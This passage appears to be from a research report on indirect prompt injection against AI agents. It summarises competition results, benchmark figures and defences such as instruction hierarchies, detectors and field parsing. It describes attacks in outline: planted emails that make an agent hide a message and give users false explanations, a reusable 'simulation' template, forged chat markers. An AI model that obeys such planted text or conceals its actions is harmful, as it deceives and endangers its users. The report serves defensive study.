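Some of the most detailed public data come from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, run by the AI security testing company Gray Swan AI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

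Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and gave the participant one place to write, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant writes the body of a marketing email in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Eighteen scenarios involved agents that call tools, 15 coding agents, and eight computer-use agents, which work from screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard.

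The rates for individual models cover 37 scenarios, leaving out four pilot ones. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, on 0.5% of about 12,000. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios and on Opus 4.5 in 13.

General ability explained little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same on a test of difficult science questions. But attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, a little over half Gemini's rate. Across all the models, the correlation between ability and resistance was so weak that it could be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more.

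Attacks succeeded most often against tool-calling agents, at a rate of 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. The coding scenarios used records of real coding sessions, so they may have been more like the examples in the models' safety training.

#### An attack had to stay hidden

In most scenarios, a participant had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. A program checked whether the agent's actions matched the attacker's goal, such as a particular tool call. A language model scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the reply had to score above 7 on each. One criterion was always concealment, which required that the reply not reveal the planted instruction or the harmful action. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used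 only the program and two used only the language model.

This requirement lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also satisfied the second judge in about 53% of those cases, for an overall rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only about 24% of the harmful actions came with a reply that satisfied the second judge, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. A user who read the other replies carefully might have noticed something wrong, but the agent had already acted by then.

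#### Attacks that work on several models

To test whether an attack on one model also works on others, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. These attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5.

The 44 attacks in the collection that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 transferred best to other models, working 44% to 81% of the time depending on the model. None of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses therefore does best to develop attacks against the most resistant one.

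Some attacks needed almost no adaptation to work across scenarios and models. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical texts that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The texts described the situation as a simulation and gave the agent false controls for it. A developer could train a model to recognize this template, but it worked on models from different companies, and the researchers see this as a sign of a general weakness in how models learn to follow instructions.

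The general style of an attack made fairly little difference to its success rate. The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful, which imitated the model's own reasoning, worked in 4.3% of attempts. Most of the others worked in 3% to 4%, and emotional appeals in 1.6%.

#### How the rules helped the attacker

Participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, and could try again after seeing the agent's response. Gray Swan asked developers to turn off any filters that normally screen for attacks. Most of the models also ran without thinking, the step in which a model reasons before it answers, so that models without this feature would not be at a disadvantage.

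Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. The rules support this, but the way they calculated the rates doesn't, because the denominator includes every attempt, even beginners' experiments and early drafts of attacks that later worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who practises in private and sends only a proven attack could do far better than the 0.5% average for Opus 4.5.

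Successes against each model also rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. They didn't slow relative to attempts, as they would have if participants had been running out of ideas, so more time would probably have produced more working attacks.

### Newer models against known attacks

All the models in the competition are now more than a version old. Gray Swan has since built a benchmark, a standard test that it can run on new models, using attacks from its competitions that worked on many models. Anthropic publishes the results in its system cards, the testing reports that come with each new model.

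Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, used 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed in one attempt and within 15 attempts.

| Test | Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
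| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| September | Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |

In July, the most resistant model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. In September it was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most other companies' models were between 24% and 53%. OpenAI and Google now offer GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the figures for those two companies are for earlier models.

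The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September, although the model's name and the company behind the benchmark stayed the same. The September benchmark included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. It also let some requests go to an older Claude model, as they can in Anthropic's products. A change this large from updating the test is a reason not to read much into differences of one or two percentage points.

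Fable 5.1's one-attempt rate of 0.1% also comes from only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Three more or three fewer would have changed the rate by more than half, though it would still have been far below GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic has released two more models since then. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the Fable 5.1 results are one version behind.

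### Results by surface, with and without safeguards

In the September benchmark, attackers who had 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools. In the competition, tool-calling agents were the most vulnerable. Computer use may have become harder to protect than tool calling, but the scenarios and models also changed, so the results don't establish a trend.

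Anthropic also uses tests in which the attacker adapts. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns by trial and error which wordings work. Gray Swan trains it on a set of scenarios using earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer ones in the same scenarios, making 200 attempts per scenario. For browsers, Anthropic uses its own collection of attacks by professional testers, making ten attempts per scenario.

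The next table gives results from the Fable 5.1 card for models with thinking turned on. Each cell shows the share of all attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. The added safeguards are probes, which check tool results for planted instructions. The browser test also adds a second check on the actions the model proposes.

| Surface | Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
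|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| | Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 0.09% (5 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger Shade | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| | Opus 5 | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |
| Computer use, Shade | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
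| | Opus 5 | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| | Opus 5 | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% (2 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The two coding tests use the same 40 scenarios, but Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Its success rate against Opus 5 was 90.93%, compared with 2.68% for the weaker version. A low success rate for one attacker therefore doesn't show that a better attacker would also fail.

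Anthropic describes the stronger test as highly permissive, because the attacker practised on its exact scenarios. A real attacker would rarely know a victim's task so precisely. However, many people give agents similar tasks, such as fixing an error in a well-known public project, and an attacker could practise on those.

The safeguards helped most in the browser, where they stopped every attack on these three models. They cut the stronger Shade's success rate on Opus 5 by four fifths, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario within its 200 attempts. In computer use, the safeguards made no measurable difference for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, although attack success rates were already so low that the test could hardly have detected a difference.

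#### When another model answers

Fable 5.1's coding results depend heavily on a different model. If a filter judges that a request might help with a cyberattack, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. In the stronger coding test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came from one of its responses. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

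The 56.87% figure is more useful to people who use the product, because they get the fallback too. But it is a poor measure of how well Fable 5.1 itself resists attack. Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that the filter classified as harmless, so the attacks in them may have been weaker.

Opus 5's attack success rate against the older Shade rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, probably because Anthropic had begun including fallbacks in the test. Opus 4.8, which is easier to mislead, gave 57% of the valid responses in September. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks, and its rate stayed at about 0.3%. The filter that triggers the fallback guards against a different danger, but here it made these attacks more likely to succeed by handing tasks to Opus 4.8.

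Against the stronger Shade, thinking halved Sonnet 5's attack success rate, from 40.30% to 19.47%, but Opus 5's rate was slightly higher with thinking than without. Gray Swan also found that the models had been thinking in some earlier runs labelled "without thinking", and the September card corrects those results.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

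1 − (1 − p)^k

In July, single attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 3.0% of the time (1 − 0.998^15), but the observed rate was 2.0%. Rounding could account for much of this gap, since a single-attempt rate of 0.15% would also be reported as 0.2% and would give 2.2%.

Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.1% of attacks succeeded on one attempt. If attempts were independent, about 38% would succeed within 15 attempts, but the observed rate was 20.0%. Repetition helped the attacker much less than it would if attempts were independent, as happens when a model is weak in some situations and strong in others.

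Suppose, for example, that 22% of the test cases have a weakness and an attack on one of these works 14% of the time, while attacks on the other 78% never work. The chance of success on one attempt is

0.22 × 0.14 = 3.1%

and the chance within 15 attempts is

0.22 × (1 − 0.86^15) = 19.7%

Both are very close to the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real pattern is certainly less regular, but these numbers are consistent with a model that is vulnerable in a few situations and rule out the same small risk in every situation.

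The computer-use tests show the same thing more directly. In July, according to Anthropic, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 on 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, whereas 15 successes spread at random would have affected about nine. A user's risk from this attacker therefore depended on the task, and in that one scenario it was about 7.5% per attempt.

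Tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, show how much clustering can slow an attacker down. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on a computer-use agent running the model, which was released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% after eight tries, but it reached 78.6% only by the 200th. With safeguards, the chance after 200 tries was 57.1%. In a coding environment, 200 attempts against the same model all failed.

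The clustering of successful attacks benefits users whose tasks are in the stronger scenarios, but they can't easily tell whether their tasks are. It also gives attackers a reason to look for weak scenarios instead of repeating attempts in strong ones. Developers can often learn more from the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack than from the average success rate, because that number shows how many kinds of task have a known weakness.

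### What a low rate means across many documents

The protection people get from a low attack success rate depends on how many planted instructions their agents read. That number is small on the open web, where Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about one page in 100,000. At that frequency, an agent that visited random pages and obeyed 0.2% of the planted instructions it read would have to read 50 million pages, on average, before obeying one.

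Email is different because an attacker can choose the recipients. The next table shows what would happen if an attacker emailed planted instructions to 1,000 people whose agents all read their mail, assuming each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

| Success rate per email | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 86% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 99% |
| 3.1% | 31 | Nearly 100% |

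Sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing, so an attack could be worthwhile even at the lowest of these success rates if one success yields valuable data. A company with many agents should therefore plan for an occasional successful attack instead of treating 0.1% as zero.

Independence is again a poor assumption if every email has the same text, and an average success rate over many drafts can greatly understate the danger from the best one. Suppose an attacker writes 500 emails, one of which works half the time on a particular model, while the others never work. The average success rate is only 0.1%. But the attacker can open an account with the same assistant, test all 500, and send the one that works to 1,000 people. About 500 of their agents would then follow its instructions. Differences among the recipients' mailboxes and requests would lower that number, and the provider might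 notice the tests or block the email after the first reports.

### How much can the benchmarks establish?

#### Fixed attacks and older targets

A benchmark of known attacks becomes less informative as developers learn what is in it. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. A model may also do well on old attacks because it was trained on similar ones, but still fail when the wording is new.

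Attacks tuned to an older model also tend to make a newer one look more secure than it would be against a determined attacker, who would practise on the newer model itself. According to Anthropic, models typically do worse on attacks from competitions they took part in, because participants often tailored their attacks to them. The company now leaves such models out of its comparisons. This makes the comparisons fairer, but every model in them faces attacks designed for other models. Shade has the same limitation, since it trains on earlier Claude models.

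Other features of the tests make attacks look easier than they are. The benchmark uses only attacks that have already worked, and Shade gets hundreds of attempts at a task it has practised on. In a deployed product, repeated failed attacks might lead someone to investigate. These biases work against the ones that make attacks look harder, and no published figure shows which are larger.

#### Companies testing their own models

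Anthropic decides which results go into its system cards, and it benefits from showing that its models are safer than its competitors'. It also proposed the competition that the benchmark grew out of, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

Several facts make the comparison more credible than an ordinary advertisement. Gray Swan, not Anthropic, ran the benchmark. It tested Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, while other companies' models ran as the public gets them, possibly with such protections. In the competition, participants saw the models under random false names, and most models faced 130 to 160 people, so Claude's low rates probably did not come from a lack of interest in attacking it. Anthropic has also published very unfavourable results, including those from the stronger Shade.

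There is therefore fairly good evidence that Claude resists attacks of this kind better than the other models tested. The exact ratios are less certain. Anthropic points out that an attack was ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5, but Opus 5's rate more than doubled when the test changed. The browser results have less outside support because Anthropic designed and ran that test.

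#### The model is only part of the product

A benchmark puts the attacker's text in a tool result, but real products sometimes present it as coming from a more trusted source. In the LivePI tests, OpenClaw labelled everyone's group-chat messages the same way as its owner's, and every group-chat attack succeeded. An attack success rate of 0.1% on planted tool results doesn't mean a model will resist an attack that its host presents as a message from the user, because models are trained to follow the user's instructions.

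The rates also cover only planted instructions. They leave out forged data fields and hostile MCP servers, which succeeded far more often in the tests described earlier than planted instructions do in these benchmarks. A company that read only the system cards could conclude that its agent was nearly safe, even though those other attacks would still work.

#### Success is not the same as harm

An attack success rate counts every success equally, whether the agent marked an email as read or added a backdoor to a company's software. Anthropic reports that all the successful browser attacks on its models were in low-severity scenarios, which is relevant to a user's risk but isn't reflected in the success rate.

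Estimating expected damage also requires knowing how often attackers try, how many attempts are caught before they do harm, and what the agent can reach. An agent that can only read public pages and answer questions may be safe enough to use even if 5% of attacks succeed. One that can pay invoices without approval may not be safe enough even at 0.1%, because an attacker needs only one large payment.

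## Can models and filters be made to ignore instructions in data?

Training and filtering can greatly reduce how often a model follows instructions planted in outside data, but neither guarantees that it never will. Defences that stop nearly all of a fixed set of attacks have often failed once attackers adapted to them. Some also stop an agent from finishing ordinary work, because they remove text it needs or teach it to ignore that text.

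### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to give text more or less authority according to its source. System messages ranked highest, user messages next, and tool results lowest. The model was supposed to follow lower-ranked instructions only if they agreed with higher-ranked ones.

The researchers trained the model on two kinds of examples. In the first, the instructions agreed. The researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different ranks, and the model learned to answer as if the whole request had come from the system message. In the second, the instructions conflicted, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked ones. The researchers treated every instruction in a search result as conflicting.

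The training improved resistance to system prompt extraction by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules, rose by more than 30% even though the training included none. But the model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's later version, which ranks the system message first, then the developer, the user and tools. It has a formal rule. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go through the sources in order of rank. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy source i, then

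Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response remains, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose a developer requires answers in English, the user wants fewer than 100 words, and a web page contains an instruction to answer in French. No answer that meets the first two requirements can be in French, so the model ignores the web page's instruction.

Taken literally, the rule doesn't rule out every planted instruction. An assistant could follow it and still email Nora's details to a stranger while summarizing Maya's tickets, because the two tasks don't conflict. Wallace and colleagues avoided this gap by also counting unrelated instructions as conflicting. That is safer, but an agent can't ignore everything its tools return.

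Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on easy tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, so that a failure would show disobedience and not a lack of ability. An attacker model wrote a lower-ranked message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised it. A short program then scored the final response. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing these counted as a failure.

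On OpenAI's fixed test of planted instructions, the model's score rose from 44% to 100% after the training, but people who could refine their attempts still sometimes succeeded. The researchers paid 127 people to attack the model on the training tasks, with bounties for success. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. When a second copy of the model checked each response, they succeeded on 7.1%.

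The training left science and mathematics scores unchanged, but the model's win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. When the training left out the harmless requests that looked forbidden, the model refused far more often.

Researchers are still changing how they train models to follow an instruction hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and penalizes serious violations more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) runs small programs to produce a right and a wrong response for each conflict.

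### Separate channels and what training optimizes

*StruQ* (2024) uses the idea behind parameterized queries. The application supplies its instructions and data separately, and software called a front end combines them into a structured query with a special separator. Unlike a database, the model has to learn this separation, so it is trained to follow only the application's instructions.

SecAlign, a later method, trains a model on pairs of responses to the same poisoned input, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the attacker. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and receives a score. In the simplified objectives below, H′ is a context containing a planted instruction, a is the correct action, and b is the action the attacker wants.

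| Method | What training optimizes | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Copying the action the model would take without the attack | Minimize −log p(a given H′) |
| SecAlign | Preferring the correct response to the hijacked one | Increase log p(a given H′) − log p(b given H′) |
| Reinforcement learning | Finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's | Maximize U × (1 − A) |

U is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task. Each is 0 otherwise. StruQ's loss is 2.3 if the model gives the correct action a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9.

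Reinforcement learning lets the agent learn from its own mistakes, but this score is crude. An agent that ignores the attack and then gives up gets 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker. This may be one reason such training can make agents worse at ordinary tasks, according to He and colleagues.

### Training against an automated attacker

A model trained on a few standard attacks may learn to recognize only those. OpenAI therefore trained an attacker model to find new ones for the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker tries an idea in a simulator, sees the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack before submitting it. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over them. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that work.

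OpenAI later built an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks in chat, but it failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

Attacks from a more successful attacker don't necessarily make better training data. He and colleagues used two existing automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. Yet after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the most effective of three new attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data gave the worse result in three of four combinations of model and training method.

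The likely reason is that both attackers kept rewording a few strategies. PIPETTE instead gives its attacker an extra reward for novelty:

extra reward = S × (1 − E)

S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. E is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well strategies already found explain the attack. An attack that only rewords one of those strategies gets a high E and therefore earns almost nothing extra.

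PIPETTE then trains the agent to check whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It also scores individual tokens, which gives the agent more information than a single score for the whole task. A token gets a higher score if the model would be more likely to write it when told to ignore the planted text than when told to obey it.

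He and colleagues tested the trained agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking, travel and workplace tasks, which they had not used in this training. The table shows results against the stronger of two automated searches, which had up to 248 attempts at each of 40 cases. Meta-SecAlign is a later version of SecAlign. SecOPD trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that is given the data without the attack.

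| Model | Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks finished with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| | SecOPD | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Its original instruction-hierarchy training | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| | The same, plus PIPETTE | 10.0% | 49.5% |

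Ranking instructions may do little to stop a persistent attacker. The search broke 37 of the 40 cases for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. PIPETTE did much better and hardly affected ordinary work, although Qwen3.6-27B finished 90.0% of its users' tasks while under attack, instead of 97.5%.

The test had only 40 cases, so PIPETTE's 2.5% is one successful attack and Meta-SecAlign's 12.5% is five. A small model wrote the attacks without being told how PIPETTE works. A stronger attacker who studied the defence would probably do better.

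### Marking outside data

Developers who can't retrain a model can change the text it reads. *Spotlighting* marks or transforms outside data so the model can distinguish it from instructions. In its simplest form, the software puts delimiters around a tool result and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) recommends the technique as part of Prompt Shields, a product that also includes a detector.

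Delimiters are easy to add but help only modestly. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, tested them on AgentDojo with three open-weight models. The strongest of three fixed attacks succeeded 22% to 30% of the time without a defence and 13% to 25% with delimiters. Repeating the user's request after the data worked better, lowering the rate to 12% to 17%. Neither method greatly reduced the share of ordinary tasks the models completed, and on two of the models both methods increased it.

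Like role markers, delimiters are only cues, and an attacker can imitate them. When He and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B with forged chat markers, spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate only from 46.2% to 45.7%.

### Detectors that scan tool results

A detector is usually a separate, smaller model that reads each tool result and flags likely attacks before the agent sees them. He et al. tested three detectors with Qwen3-4B against five fixed attacks.

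| Detector | Average attack success rate | User tasks finished under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 36.1% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |

All three stopped attacks, but they also stopped some of the user's work, because the software discarded any flagged result entirely. If an email contains both a meeting time and a planted instruction, the agent loses the meeting time too. PromptGuard's results varied widely around its average. It stopped every instance of two of the attacks but let another succeed 31% of the time.

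False alarms cause the same loss when there is no attack. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B finished 37.1% of ordinary tasks with a detector based on the language model DeBERTa, down from 83.5%. PromptGuard and PIGuard caused no such loss with Qwen3-4B, so the loss depends on the detector and the data.

### One detector, two false-alarm rates

Published false-alarm rates can depend on what the developers count as an alarm. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, a defence they had built. CASCADE applies fixed rules to each text and compares its meaning to known examples, then allows the text, blocks it or sends it to a person for review.

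They ran it on 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were malicious. The same decisions give two very different results.

| What counts as an alarm | Malicious texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking or sending to a person | 94.8% | 11.7% |
| Blocking only | 0.8% | 1.5% |

CASCADE's detection rate of 94.8% and false-alarm rate of 1.5% are both accurate, but they depend on different ways of counting. CASCADE blocked only 51 texts and referred 68.5% of the total to a person. Most of the test texts were malicious, so a normal workload would produce fewer referrals. But CASCADE referred 155 of the 1,521 harmless texts, about one in ten, which would still be a heavy burden for a busy agent.

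Adding a local language model to review some of the referrals changed 1,492 of them to blocks. CASCADE then blocked 42.3% of the malicious texts and 4.7% of the harmless ones. Its scores did not change under the broader way of counting.

The test texts also made the detector, CASCADE, look better than it was. About two thirds of them were wrapped in fixed sentences that imitated tool traffic, and the sentences around malicious texts differed from those around harmless ones. A rule based only on these added sentences caught 72.8% of the malicious texts with no false alarms. On distinct texts without the added sentences, CASCADE caught 85.8% of the malicious ones and flagged 21.1% of the harmless ones.

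The records also showed that a bug had caused all 23 wrongful blocks in the run without the language model. A check designed for outgoing responses was running on the first 100 characters of each incoming text. One of the blocked texts was a question about resetting a forgotten password.

Other MCP defences have equally variable results. MCPShield, for example, refused between 2.4% and 29.4% of harmless servers, depending on the model that ran it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend publishing how many texts a system allows, blocks and refers, which would let buyers see the workload that comes with a detection rate.

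### Passing on only the fields a task needs

A parser only has to find the data that the agent needs, so unlike a detector, it doesn't have to recognize attacks. Before a tool runs, Yu and colleagues' system asks a language model what data the agent expects, what format it should have and what values would make sense. After the tool runs, the model extracts only that data.

Suppose Maya's assistant needs a customer's email address to send a reply. The tool returns the whole contact record:

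```json
{
  "name": "Tom Reed",
  "email": "tom.reed@example.com",
  "phone": "555-0142",
  "address": "12 Mill Lane",
  "notes": "[Planted text asking for other customers' records]"
}
```

The assistant expects one value in the form of an email address, so the parser passes on only this:

```json
{"email": "tom.reed@example.com"}
```

The planted text never reaches the agent, however persuasive it is. The method is less useful when the agent needs free text, for example to summarize an email. For these cases, Yu and colleagues added a second step that gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model removes the part that triggered the call.

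The next table shows results with both steps, against the strongest of the three fixed attacks.

| Model | Attack success rate, before and after | Ordinary tasks finished with no attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.5% → 0.5% | 61.9% → 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.2% → 0.0% | 49.5% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% → 0.1% | 83.5% → 45.4% |

Almost no attacks succeeded, but Qwen3-32B lost nearly half of its useful work. Much of the loss came from the second step, which often removed harmless text. With only the parsing step, and a parser that had access to the whole conversation, Qwen3-32B finished 72.2% of its tasks, and the average attack success rate stayed below 1%. Parsing alone seems a better tradeoff for most uses.

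The parser is a language model that reads the planted text, so an attacker could target it instead of the agent. Yu and colleagues did not test attacks designed to do this. For simple fields such as dates and email addresses, ordinary code could check the format more reliably.

Parsing also can't detect a false value in the right format, such as an attacker's address in Tom's `email` field. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which attackers exploit with forged data fields.

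### When attackers adapt to the defence

Most of the low rates above come from tests with fixed attacks, written without knowledge of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

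Spotlighting and repeating the user's request both did badly against adaptive attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both methods. More than 500 participants in a competition found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on repeating the request.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that none of the 12 defences, which included StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, was robust. *StruQ* had reported security against a wide class of human-written attacks, including adaptive ones. Both reports can be accurate because "adaptive" covers anything from a few manual revisions to a long automated search.

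Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. That effort still matters to users, because a defence that turns a one-minute attack into a week's work will deter some criminals. They also tested each defence alone. In Guo and colleagues' tests, a second model that checked responses slowed an automated attacker, even though such checks had added little against fixed attacks.

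A low attack success rate is more informative if developers also report how many attempts attackers had, what those attackers knew about the defence, and how much ordinary work the agent still finished.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic disagree

OpenAI and Anthropic hold fairly similar positions on prompt injection, though they emphasize different things. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, while Anthropic has emphasized falling attack rates. But when Anthropic announced improved results for Claude Opus 4.5, it also called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and said that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. Both companies use reinforcement learning against planted instructions, add other safeguards and expect further progress.

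They differ more on filters. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that a filter between an agent and the outside world usually misses fully developed attacks. These attacks increasingly resemble con artists' stories, so detecting one is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such email attack that worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing.

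Detectors did better in Anthropic's tests. The company ran an automated attacker against its browser extension, combining known techniques and allowing 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.0% against the newer Opus 4.5. The extension's original safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 7.6%, but improved detectors and a better response to what they found lowered it to 1.4%. The same improvements lowered the rate for Sonnet 4 to 2.0%, so in this test they reduced successful attacks more than switching to the newer model did.

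These results don't refute OpenAI's argument, because a detector may catch combinations of known techniques and still miss a plausible, carefully written email. OpenAI published no detection rates with its argument, so it is unclear how much the two disagree.

Anthropic says that human experts are consistently better than automated systems at discovering creative attacks, while OpenAI says that its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. A company that used only one of these methods would probably miss attacks that the other finds.

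OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person, but notes that using one may not always be feasible or affordable. It advises developers to ask what controls a company would place on a human employee in the same job. For example, a support worker who can issue refunds will sometimes believe a false story, so companies limit how much the worker can refund.

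## Can the software around a model limit the damage?

Software outside a model can limit the damage even when an attack deceives the model completely. But it can't detect whether a permitted action is based on false information, and the strictest designs prevent agents from finishing many ordinary tasks.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives designers the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do at a user's request could also happen because the model made a mistake or followed a planted instruction.

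### Removing part of the lethal trifecta

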